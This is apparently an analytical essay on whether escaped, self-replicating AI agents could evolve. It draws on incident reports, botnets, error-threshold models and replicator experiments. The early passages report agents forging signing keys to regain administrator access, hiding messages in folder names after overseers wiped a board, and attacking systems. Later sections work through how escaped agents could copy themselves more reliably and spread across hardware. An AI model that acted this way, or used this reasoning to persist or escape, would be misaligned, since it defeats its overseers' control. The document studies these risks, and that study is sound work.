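These techniques varied, agents copied them as files, and some techniques left many more copies than others. Lewontin's conditions do not say where variation must come from, so the techniques can meet them even if agents devised the improvements deliberately. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the earlier methods failed to spread. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents made errors, so the details of who copied whom are somewhat uncertain. Even if the techniques evolved, the agents may not have, just as songs can spread and change among people without changing the people's genes.

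Material also passed between agents that had no contact with each other. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing keys and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Using this material did not make them the earlier agents' offspring, just as a hermit crab is not the offspring of the snail whose shell it uses.

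Training also gave the agents a shared tendency to leave notes in shared systems. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes done this during training, that other agents had used the notes to collaborate, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI replaced its Artifactory store on 6 July, it wiped the messages on an earlier board. Agents had new boards running within three days, and on the main one they wrote messages as folder names instead of files. The tendency survived the wipe, probably because it was in the weights. But training had changed a single set of weights that all later agents of that model ran, so the tendency added no variation among them, and selection could not have favoured some of them over others because of it.

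The incident offers some evidence about continuity. Several agents seem to have crashed their own runs while altering the system that handled their tool calls. During one series of experiments on 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the experiments were the cause. If they were, fairly small mistakes in the software an agent runs on can stop it, which is one reason to score the improvising copies no higher than medium on C.

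Survival depended heavily on outside events. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed them. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day, so whatever influence they had over the others did not keep them running.

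Other agents took serious risks with their own runs to get information for the group, for example by trying to bring down the program they were supposed to attack. In a population that reproduced, an inherited tendency to do this would become rarer unless it helped enough other agents that shared it. Among agents without offspring, the tendency could not spread or die out this way.

### Botnets

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* describes a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes, roughly a thousand times as many members as the message board had. Google's analysts have high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, created the botnet deliberately. Videostrong put the malware into the boxes' built-in software, so the network grew as more people bought boxes, and one box did not have to infect another. If an owner removed the malware,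 the box reinstalled it from a stored copy at the next restart, which kept an existing member in the network without producing a new one.

Since at least late 2024, Videostrong has turned the malware from simple one-stage programs into a three-stage system: a backdoor that communicates with the operator, a loader that helps evade security scans, and modules that make money, for instance through advertising fraud. More recently, it has phased out the loader in favour of smaller programs that each load a single module. Someone who saw only the successive versions might think they were adaptations that had evolved under pressure from security software.

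There may even have been some selection, if the programmers kept designs that escaped detection and dropped those that did not. But it would have acted on the programmers' designs. A box that happened to avoid detection did not produce more boxes like itself, and people made the new versions. On the five measures, XCPE therefore looks much like the central fleet, with human programmers in place of the central copy.

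Self-spreading worms are closer to the improvising copies, because a worm's own activity produces its offspring. A worm's fidelity is near 1 and its variation near 0, since people have to write any new versions. Improvising agents could in principle write new versions themselves, but their revisions would affect selection only if later copies received them.

The size of XCPE also gives a rough idea of how long competition between improvising copies might stay low. If 300 agents each needed one machine and had access to as many machines as that network had boxes, they could double twelve times, to about 1.2 million, before running short. No model yet runs well enough on such a box to copy itself, so the real supply would be smaller. If only 5,000 suitable machines were within reach, four doublings would fill nearly all of them. α could therefore stay low for months or for only a few weeks,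 depending on what hardware the agents need and how quickly they double.

### How far "marginal" fits

The improvising copies are marginal in the loose sense. It is clear enough who the members are and which agent made which, but there is very little for selection to act on. If none of their differences pass to their copies, they arguably fail Lewontin's second condition and are only multiplying. Complete failure seems unlikely, since most parents would probably hand over at least a few files. For the population to become more Darwinian, parents would first have to copy their set-ups more faithfully. Heritable variation would then rise too, because the set-ups already differ. Luck would still account for most of the differences in reproduction, but selection could begin to favour the better set-ups.

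Calling the central fleet a "marginal" Darwinian population is too generous. The best reason to deny that it is one at all is that its workers don't reproduce. A low score is for populations whose members do reproduce but in which selection can have little effect. The same objection applies to the agents in the Hugging Face incident and the boxes in the XCPE botnet.

HIV also relies on outside machinery and is still a paradigm case, but the structure of the virus determines what the infected cell builds. In the fleet, the centre builds every worker from its own files, so a replacement would be the same whichever worker had failed. If the centre began to copy the files of its most successful workers, much as a pigeon breeder selects birds, a worker's own features would affect how many later workers resembled it. Intrinsic dependence is therefore the first score that would have to rise in the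 fleet.

The mixed agents are "marginal" in Godfrey-Smith's stricter sense, because it is doubtful whether they form a population at all. They might be several small populations that happened to escape at about the same time. They already vary a lot, so to become more Darwinian they would first need more reproductive competition, in a form that let one kind of agent replace another. If the different kinds never came to need the same machines or accounts, each would have to be scored separately, and a kind consisting of a few hundred copies of one model would start where the improvising copies do.

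## From improvised to standardized copying

With standardized copying, an agent's descendants would not have to start from scratch. A parent would hand over its whole working set-up as files, with a fixed procedure for installing it and perhaps a test that the new copy must pass. People who run servers already do something similar with container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

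Packaging of this kind would raise copying fidelity. A population can stop evolving if fidelity is too low or too high. A simple model gives the lower limit, but how much copying error remains under selection has to be determined by experiment. The most direct evidence comes from digital organisms and very small language models.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for a population to keep what selection has favoured. He was interested in the first self-copying molecules, but the argument applies to anything that makes copies with errors. In its simplest form, a population contains one favoured type and many inferior ones. For every copy that an inferior member makes, a member of the favoured type makes σ copies. The favoured type depends on *L* heritable units, and copying gets each unit wrong with probability *u*. If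 errors are independent, the chance that a copy has none is

*Q* = (1 − *u*)^*L*.

Let *x* be the favoured type's share of the population. Its share in the next generation is

*x*′ = σ*Qx* / (σ*x* + 1 − *x*),

where the top line counts the exact copies of the favoured type and the bottom line counts all copies of every type. When the favoured type is rare, the bottom line is close to 1, so the share grows by a factor of about σ*Q* per generation. The favoured type therefore persists only if

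σ(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1.

This is the error threshold. Below it, the favoured type disappears even though its members make the most copies, because too few of those copies are exact. Above it, the favoured type settles at a share of (σ*Q* − 1)/(σ − 1), and its faulty copies make up the rest.

Suppose an agent's set-up consists of 400 instructions, such as which packages to install, in what order and with which settings. The table shows what happens at three error rates.

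| Errors per instruction | Exact copies of a 400-instruction set-up | Advantage (σ) needed to persist | Longest set-up that a twofold advantage can preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 7.4 | about 138 instructions |
| 0.05% | 82% | 1.2 | about 1,390 instructions |
| 0.005% | 98% | 1.02 | about 13,900 instructions |

Even a set-up that let an agent make twice as many copies of itself would vanish if agents got 0.5% of the instructions wrong when copying. If every agent had the set-up at the start, only 13% would have it after one generation and about 3% after two. At an error rate of 0.05%, the same set-up would hold steady in about 64% of the population.

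Standardization works mainly by reducing the number of things that can go wrong, so agents could get from the first row to the second without becoming ten times more careful. They could put 360 of the 400 instructions into a script, which a computer copies exactly, and improvise only the other 40 at the old error rate. About 82% of the copies would then be exact, as in the second row.

The model makes strong assumptions: the population is so large that luck doesn't matter, no error ever reverses an earlier one, all the inferior types are equally good, and any single error removes the whole advantage. Real set-ups would tolerate more errors. If half of all errors were harmless, the first row would require an advantage of 2.7 instead of 7.4. A copy might also notice a missing step and repair it, so only unrepaired errors would count. Errors would probably cluster too, since one bad decision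 early in an installation can spoil many later steps. For a given average number of errors, clustering leaves more copies with none.

Other errors would be fatal. A copy with the wrong start-up command never runs, so it cannot crowd out other agents, but the population could go extinct if too many copies fail. If each parent completes *R* copies before it stops running and any error is fatal, the population survives only if *RQ* is greater than 1. At an error rate of 0.5%, each parent would need to complete more than seven copies to replace itself.

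### Replicators from random programs

The threshold applies only once something already copies itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated whether copying can begin without a designer. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 characters each, written in an extension of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions. In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, but nothing in the system rewarded copying.

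Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and about as often when the researchers switched off random background mutation. When the researchers planted a single hand-written replicator in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without a planted replicator, only 3 of 1,000 runs ended in a takeover within 128 rounds, so few of the replicators in the longer runs can have been present from the start.

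Replicators seem to arise more easily when they can be short. In a variant of the language Forth, where a single character can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers managed to write was 60 characters long, and none arose by itself in billions of executions. Length may not be the whole explanation, because none arose in a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-character replicator either. Short replicators also contain less information for copying errors to destroy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that high mutation rates limit how much information a population can preserve, but their replicators were small enough to stay far from that limit.

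They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, revises that conclusion. The original experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, whereas the new ones test each program directly. On average, the interacting soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tests, compared with 29 million for drawing programs completely at random. But random drawing needed only 450,000 tests when the researchers drew about half the characters from the language's few working instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but they need it to spread, because they do so by overwriting other programs.

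A language-model agent is very unlikely to originate this way. If about one in 29 million random strings of 64 characters can copy itself, chance will almost never produce a working program of a thousand characters or more. The replicating language models that do exist were designed by language models.

### Selection for better copying

The preprint *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes replicators made from language models small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Each model has memorized the text of a computer program, which serves as its genome. A fixed environment prompts the model to write out the program and then runs it. The program trains a new model to write out the same text, and the cycle repeats. Because a language model chooses each character by probability, it sometimes writes a wrong one, and the next model learns the altered text.

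Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 characters long, and ran the experiments under Hintze's supervision. Other models can also write such a genome if they are capable enough. Given only a description of the box and the kind of network required, five of nine flagship models wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, but none of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally did.

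The first replicator copied itself well, with 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring exact over three generations. If errors were independent, that is about one error per 5,400 characters. Every error was fatal, though, because nearly any change to a short program breaks it. One offspring saved the new model under a misspelled name, and the box could not find it. After Hintze added comments, which the computer copies but never runs, harmless errors could be inherited. A change to one word in a comment appeared in all 20 of the mutant's offspring and in all 20 offspring of one of those.

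To test whether selection could improve copying, Hintze deliberately built a poor replicator. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 short lines of arithmetic that together set the next model's size and how it trained. An error in one of these lines could not crash the program, and usually made the next model only slightly better or worse at memorizing its genome. Hintze had thus raised continuity (C), one of the five measures, by hand.

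The population had room for 100 models, and each received the same computing budget. A model's own training came out of this budget first, and the rest could be used to produce offspring. The ancestor had enough left for 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies. This was barely above the level at which a population would die out if every copying error were fatal. In the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, 88 worked, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies.

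Two mutations explain the improvement. Each deleted a line break between two of the arithmetic lines, which disabled both lines. One mutation made the model slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster. The share of exact copies rose from 2 in 24 in the ancestor to 12 in 21 and then 21 in 25 in the mutants that first carried these changes. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

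This was a single population whose ancestor copied poorly enough that large gains were easy. Even so, it is direct evidence that selection can make a language model's copying more reliable without anyone choosing the better copiers. Accurate models spread because more of their offspring worked, and the box never inspected a genome.

An earlier population with the same ancestor went extinct in generation 18. Hintze had given models a better chance of becoming parents the faster they copied themselves, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant had destroyed its arithmetic lines, so it hardly trained its successor and copied itself extremely fast. It took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17, but its offspring could not reproduce.

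The rule for choosing parents was artificial, and it made the collapse much worse. Under the main experiment's fixed budget, a mutant that skipped all training could have produced 40 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24, which is far too few to fill the population at once. But escaped agents could make a milder version of this mistake. An agent that installed its copies carelessly might start the most copies but leave the fewest descendants, while its failed copies used up machines that other agents needed.

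### Why selection lowers mutation rates

Hintze's population competed only at copying, so an error was nearly always harmful. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that when a population also has to adapt to its surroundings, selection usually doesn't settle on the error rate that produces the fastest adaptation.

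The researchers used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that evolved the ability to perform certain logical operations ran faster. The researchers first ran populations at 15 different fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that ended up fittest had about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. At that rate, fewer than 1% of copies are exact, which means many of the mutations must have done little harm.

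When the mutation rate could itself evolve, it fell far below the best rate, even in populations that started above it. Those populations ended up nearly ten orders of magnitude less fit than populations held at the best rate, and populations that started below it did even worse.

In a direct contest between two kinds of program that differed only in mutation rate, the kind with a rate of zero drove the kind with a rate of 4.6 extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. A high mutation rate produces damaged offspring in every generation, and the lineage may die out before a useful mutation appears.

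The result depends on how far away the next improvement is. Clune and colleagues also built a simpler world in which they could control whether programs had to pass through worse versions before reaching better ones. Selection brought the mutation rate close to the best value when there was no such barrier or only a narrow one, but orders of magnitude below it when the barriers were wide. The fall reinforced itself, because a population that mutates less waits longer for its next improvement. High continuity therefore makes improvements easier to reach and also helps selection preserve the mutations that reach them.

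Selection for accurate copying should be especially strong in populations that reproduce without sex. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues explain why in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*. In an asexual lineage, a gene that improves copying stays with the genome it protects, and its advantage is roughly the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation. If it prevents one harmful mutation per hundred offspring, its carriers gain about 1%. Sexual reproduction separates the gene from the undamaged genome after a few generations, so the advantage shrinks. Agents that copied themselves whole, without exchanging parts, would resemble the asexual case.

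Yet no known organism copies itself perfectly. The geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked in 1937 why selection had not reduced mutation to zero, according to *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. One answer is that more accurate copying takes more time and energy, though Lafond and colleagues find good evidence of this only in RNA viruses. Another, called the drift barrier, is that each further improvement in copying prevents fewer mutations, until its advantage is so small that whether it spreads depends on chance. Mutations that damage the copying machinery, which are probably more common than those that improve it, then keep the mutation rate from falling any further.

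The barrier should be lower in larger populations, where luck matters less. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that mutation rates fall as a species' effective population size (roughly the number of individuals that contribute to later generations) rises. The pattern holds broadly across the tree of life, but its cause is less certain. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of vertebrates in which generation time explained the mutation rate and population size had no independent effect.

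In organisms with a single set of genes, selection has difficulty favouring an advantage smaller than about one divided by the effective population size. Among 300 escaped agents, this barrier would be about 0.3%, or one copy rescued in every 300. But the barrier matters only if agents have to evolve accuracy in small steps, and they can already copy files accurately. Copying and checking files also takes very little computing power, so the resources needed for accuracy are not an obstacle either.

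Selection can sometimes lead to higher mutation rates. In one laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli*, a mutation after about 25,000 generations raised the mutation rate 150-fold, and two later mutations each halved it. A gene that causes mutations can spread along with a useful mutation it produces, and this is more likely when many improvements are available. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* argues that poorly adapted populations can also benefit from mutating more. Newly escaped agents might well be poorly adapted, so selection could at first tolerate a good deal of change.

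### Mutating weights and frozen populations

In Hintze's first experiments, the text was the genome and training rebuilt the weights in every generation. In a later experiment, the weights were the genome. The model wrote out a program that loaded the model's weights, changed a few at random and saved the result as its child. The child then used the changed weights to write out its own version of the program.

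The same text also contained a controller for a simple game, in which an agent must catch narrow falling blocks and avoid wide ones. Models with better controllers had more children. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, an average of about one of a child's 10,761 weights changed, and about a third of children had no changes.

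None of the populations improved much. The ancestor handled 50% of the test blocks correctly, and its working descendants averaged only 57 to 60%. The share of models that worked at all declined, faster at higher mutation rates, and at the highest rate most populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. The program code took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters and the controller only a small part, so most mutations that changed the text hit the code that the model needed to reproduce.

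Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided extinction by ceasing to mutate. In each, the models had begun to write a hash sign in the middle of the line of Python code that changed the weights. Python ignores everything after a hash sign on a line, so the program still ran and saved the weights but no longer altered them. After that, only a mistake in writing out the program could have started mutation again.

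A frozen population copies itself so exactly that it no longer evolves. All twelve independently froze in the same way, and this way of freezing spread for the same reason that the non-mutating programs won in Avida. A model that doesn't mutate loses no children to harmful mutations, while its rivals keep losing some. On the five measures, a frozen population has perfect fidelity and no heritable variation.

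Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by barring any child identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out. Some melted down, and others had too few children that differed from their parents. Forcing a population to keep changing did not help when most of the changes that mattered were damaging.

### Changing one part and protecting the rest

The same game was much easier for a lineage that confined its mutations to the controller. The genome was again a text. Its training program trained the new model on several versions of the controller, each with a few letters changed at random, but on only one version of everything else. The model therefore learned to copy the rest of the text consistently while varying the controller. Each child differed from its parent in about 4 of the controller's 64 letters, and on average 16 of 20 children were identical to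 their parent everywhere else.

The lineage started at a score of 47.5%. Within eight steps it had passed 77.5%, the highest score possible without memory, and it reached a perfect score at step 107. The run took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

At each step, an outside program scored 20 children and continued with the best one that could reproduce, so this was not natural selection in a free-running population. The search progressed at about the same speed when Hintze ran it on the controller alone, without a language model, so the model preserved the improvements but did not help to find them. The comparison with mutating weights isn't quite fair either, because no outside program picked the single best child in those populations. Still, this search reached a perfect score in 107 steps, while those populations stayed near 60% for thousands of generations, and Hintze attributes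 the success to confining mutation to the controller. Similarly, in some disease-causing bacteria, a few stretches of DNA mutate much more often than the rest.

Software agents already combine weights that rarely change with text that is easy to edit. An agent would risk little by rewriting its list of targets, but rewriting its start-up code could end its lineage. Standardized copying would help most if it kept the parts every copy needs unchanged and let the rest vary.

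Protection also has to be maintained, because copying errors gradually destroy whatever a lineage doesn't use. Outside the controller, nothing rewarded the lineage for staying efficient, and a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources each copy needed. At step 97, another mutation damaged the part of the program that varied the controller, so it could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters. A different lineage carried 100 question-and-answer lines that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 lines contained errors, and the model answered 84 questions correctly.

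### What carries over to large models

The most important difference between large models and Hintze's is that large models don't have to write out their own contents to reproduce, because an agent can copy the weight file exactly. If a one-terabyte file had the error rate of Hintze's first replicator, every copy would contain about 190 million errors. Because ordinary file copying avoids these errors, a large model's weights can persist without selection to maintain them, and an escaped agent would keep its knowledge of chemistry or French even if it never used it.

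The extinctions that followed when weights mutated probably don't carry over to escaped agents. An escaped agent wouldn't have to change its weights at random, and the extinctions happened in models of about 10,000 weights whose main skill was reproducing one fragile program. A large model also couldn't easily reproduce the way Hintze's first replicators did. Training one from scratch is too expensive, and in a separate experiment a small commercial model passed on only part of its knowledge when it taught its child.

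Hintze concludes that a language model that replicates by copying its own file does not evolve. This is true of the weights, but if copies also passed on their harnesses, prompts and notes, the population could evolve while every member ran identical weights. Exact copying would then be an advantage, because the smaller files could change while the complicated weights they depend on stayed intact.

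The pressure towards reliable copying does carry over. In the 400-instruction example, cutting the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05% gives an agent about six times as many exact copies for the same number of attempts, a far larger benefit than most mutations bring. This improvement would also be easy to pass on, because a packaged set-up can include the script that does the packaging. If one agent worked this out, its descendants could copy themselves without improvising.

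Copying might become standardized without selection. Programmers write deployment scripts every day, so a capable agent could write one before making its first copy. If several agents did so independently, copying fidelity would rise across the population in a single generation, and the population would become better able to evolve before selection had favoured any of the agents.

The pressure toward accurate copying would continue past the level useful for evolution. Once an agent's whole set-up was one file with a check for errors, its copies could be perfect, and the population could stop changing as completely as Hintze's twelve did. Further evolution would then depend on agents that deliberately changed their own files.

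Deliberate changes differ from random mutations in ways that affect whether selection would suppress them. Suppose exact copiers each leave one working copy per generation. Revisers also start by leaving one copy each, but they change their set-up every time they copy it. One revision in 20 breaks the copy, one in 10 lets it leave 20% more copies than its parent did, and the rest have no effect. In a large population, the revisers are 8% behind after three generations, but their improvements accumulate and they are ahead by the sixth. If only one revision in 100 is an improvement, they fall almost 30% behind and need about 17 generations to catch up. A small group of revisers could easily die out by chance in that time.

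Agents could reduce the early losses by testing each revision on one copy and keeping the old version until the new one worked. Organisms cannot do this, so the results from Avida may overstate how strongly selection would favour exact copying among agents. But the example assumes that improvements never run out. Once they do, a descendant that stops revising leaves about 5% more working copies than one that continues, so selection again favours stopping.

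A capable agent might also choose to stop its lineage from changing, for instance because it wanted its descendants to keep its goals. Hintze asks whether such a model would prefer perfect copies or the chance to adapt, but the experiments can't answer this because the tiny models didn't choose anything. The hash sign that stopped their lineages from changing was a copying accident that happened to keep their descendants alive.

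## Passing on notes, tools and learned changes

An agent's revisions to its own files change its descendants only if it passes the revised files on. The things it might pass on vary widely in size. *Personality self-replicators* puts the text files that define an OpenClaw-like agent at about 50 kilobytes. Jamieson O'Reilly's example of a model moving across a company's network, reported by Futurism, involved 100 gigabytes, two million times as much.

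The table compares what a parent could pass on. The rows on weights and teaching follow Hintze, who compared several ways a language model might reproduce.

| What the parent passes on | How exactly it is copied | Where new differences come from | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Exactly as a file, loosely if an agent summarizes them | What each agent adds, deletes or gets wrong | A few kilobytes, plus the time to read them |
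| Prompt | Exactly as a file | Rewording | Almost nothing |
| Harness code | Exactly as a file | Edits to tools and instructions | A few small files, plus any testing |
| Weights, unchanged | Exactly | None | A file of several gigabytes to more than a terabyte |
| Fine-tuned weights | Exactly, once they exist | Further training on new examples | A training run, plus the file |
| Knowledge taught to a new model | Only in part | Gaps and errors in the parent's lessons | Billions of tokens and days of processor time |

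A computer copies notes as exactly as it copies weights, but notes change once agents start to edit them. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent eventually has to shorten a file that every generation adds to, and it may cut something that a descendant needs. Editing also takes time on slow hardware. At the 0.39 tokens per second that Anthropic got from 15 television boxes, writing a 2,700-token summary (roughly 2,000 words) would take almost two hours.

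Two hours is still short compared with the time it takes to set up a copy. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device if it ran at the speed of these boxes. Notes that prevented one failed attempt would save many times those two hours.

### Learned changes in the weights

An agent could also store what it learns in its weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Hintze describes, but did not test, a version in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy on a collection of texts that it has inherited and altered.

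Fine-tuning would make copying harder. A fine-tuned agent's copies could not just download the public weights, so the agent would have to send them its own weights, unless the changes fitted into a small add-on file. Training would also be difficult on weak hardware, so escaped agents would probably store most of what they learned as text.

Hintze did test a third option, in which a parent writes text to train a new model from scratch or nearly so. He used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, with about 0.6 billion parameters. The child learned to reproduce almost exactly the program text that served as its genome, but it acquired only part of its parent's knowledge, even though the training took billions of tokens and days of processor time.

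The genome probably did better because it is short and always the same, so the child could memorize it. A parent's knowledge is spread over everything it might write on any subject, and even a very large sample leaves out much of it. If each child kept 90% of what its parent knew, about 35% would be left after ten generations. Hintze concludes that reproduction by teaching remains technically and economically infeasible for large models.

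### Lamarckian inheritance

Lamarckian inheritance is the passing on of characteristics that a parent acquired during its life. It is named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who made it part of his theory of evolution in the early nineteenth century. In the usual example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach high leaves and then has longer-necked young. With minor exceptions, animals do not inherit this way. Practising the piano does not alter the DNA in a pianist's eggs or sperm, so the pianist's children do not inherit the skill.

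An agent that learns how to set up a new kind of device and writes the method into its copies' notes passes on an acquired characteristic. Digital Trends makes the comparison with Lamarck in its account of Anthropic's experiments. A commenter under *Personality self-replicators* expects it to become common for agents to work out which changes would help them work better and then deploy a copy with those changes.

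Inheritance of this kind can greatly speed up adaptation. Suppose a setting lets an agent leave 20% more copies, and one agent in 1,000 has it by accident. If the setting spreads only because its carriers leave more copies, it takes about 38 generations to reach half of the population. Now suppose each agent without the setting has an even chance of discovering it before making copies, and passes it on if it does. After four generations, about 94% of the population has the setting, even if it doesn't help agents leave more copies.

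The same example shows how Lamarckian inheritance can blur selection. An observer who saw the setting spread to 94% of agents might mistake that for strong selection, when most of the spread came from agents finding the setting independently. Learning can also remove the differences that selection acts on. If the copies of a badly configured agent soon learn to do as well as other agents' copies, their parent's poor configuration has no lasting effect on the lineage.

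Lamarckian inheritance also makes fidelity (H) harder to define. If an agent is copied after weeks of learning, the copy may be identical to its parent at that moment but hardly resemble the parent when it started. Anyone measuring H has to decide which version of the parent to compare the copy with. For selection, what matters is whether copies inherit whatever made their parent more successful than others.

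### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates selection from changes that happen between parent and offspring. Let *z* be a trait with a numerical value, such as an agent's chance of success when it tries to set up a copy. Let *w* be the number of copies an agent leaves, and Δ*z* the difference between the average value of *z* in those copies and its value in the parent. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is then

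Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*,

where a bar means an average over the parents, Cov is the covariance and E is also an average over the parents. The first term is positive if agents with high values of *z* leave more copies than others, and this is the part due to selection. The second term is the average difference between copies and their parents, with each parent counted in proportion to the number of copies it leaves. It covers copying errors as well as learning that a parent passes on.

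In a hypothetical population of 200 agents, 100 have a success rate of 0.4 and leave one copy each, and the other 100 have a success rate of 0.6 and leave three copies each. The parents, whose average success rate was 0.5, then stop running. If every copy did as well as its parent, the next generation would have 100 agents at 0.4 and 300 at 0.6, for an average of 0.55. But each parent also passes on notes that raise its copies' success rate by 0.1, so the new average is 0.65.

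The equation gives the same answer. The average number of copies is 2. The average of *w* times *z* is (1 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6)/2 = 1.1, and subtracting 2 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.1. Dividing by 2 gives 0.05 for selection. Every copy gains 0.1 from the notes, so the second term is 0.10. The average rises by 0.15 in total, and two-thirds of that comes from learning passed on through the notes.

Changing the assumptions changes the balance between the terms:

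| What happens | Selection | Change between parent and copy | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies match their parents | +0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Notes add 0.1 to every copy | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.65 |
| Notes add 0.1, but every agent leaves two copies | 0 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Notes raise the weaker group's copies to 0.6 and do nothing for the rest | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| Notes contain a false lesson that costs every copy 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.50 |

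In the fourth row, the average has risen, but all the copies now succeed at the same rate, so selection has no differences in this trait to act on in the next generation. In the last row, selection is as strong as in the first row, but bad notes cancel its effect, so the average doesn't change.

The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it cannot predict what a population will do next. A positive first term also does not prove that the trait caused the extra copies, since the more successful agents may simply have had better locations.

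### Anthropic's notes experiment

The Anthropic study of October 2026 also tested whether a small model benefits from its predecessors' experience. Instances of Qwen3.5-9B tried to get a model running, and later instances could read material that earlier ones had produced. The Czech news site Volný describes this material as notes passed from one generation to the next, while the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, describes it as records of what the predecessors had done. Both report that the share of successful set-ups rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Digital Trends gives only the upper figure and says the model reached it by the fifth generation.

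If the first generation scored 45%, there were four handovers, and the average gain per handover was between 4 and 10 percentage points. The press reports do not explain the range, which might reflect different devices or different ways of handing over the material. It is also unclear how much of the material was raw record and how much was notes that the model chose to write. This matters for inheritance because a raw record grows without any judgement by the model, while useful notes depend on the model working out why an attempt failed.

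Raising the success rate from 45% to 84% would matter to a slow replicator, because it would cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2. If every attempt took 28 to 51 hours, whether or not it succeeded, the average time per working set-up would fall from 62–113 hours to 33–61 hours. This calculation is rough, because the time estimate is for television boxes and the success rates may come from other hardware.

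None of the three reports describes any selection. The instances all ran the same model, and the reports don't mention successful instances having more successors than unsuccessful ones, or anyone discarding the worse notes. If every instance contributed equally, the first term of the Price equation was zero and the whole gain of 16 to 39 points came from the second, as notes accumulated. If the researchers had passed on only the notes from successful runs, there would have been selection, but the researchers would have been doing it.

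The instances probably did not reproduce either, since no small model in Anthropic's tests completed the replication sequence on its own. The small model's "generations" were therefore presumably successive runs that Anthropic started. The result is good evidence that text can carry useful experience from one run of a small model to the next, as Lamarckian inheritance requires, but it provides little evidence about whether a free-running population would evolve.

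Two comparisons would help show where the gain came from. One would give some instances notes of the same length about an unrelated task, to check whether the content of the notes made the difference. The other would let a single instance make five attempts and keep its own notes. If that instance improved as much as the five generations did, the gain would come from repeated practice, and inheritance would matter only because it lets the practice continue after an agent stops running. The press reports mention neither comparison.

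### Selection without learning in a simulated market

In the same month, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) published *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, which reported an experiment with the opposite design, selecting among agents that could not learn. Each population had 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before its task. They had no memory, received no feedback, and did not know how the market paid them.

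Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. The first market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The second had no fines but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. To break even, an agent therefore had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and keep its answers to 100 tokens in the second. At the start, the average agent was right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so it would have gone bankrupt by the fifth round in either market.

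Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without money, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The population still had heritable variation, but no prompt was more likely to be copied than any other.

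The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

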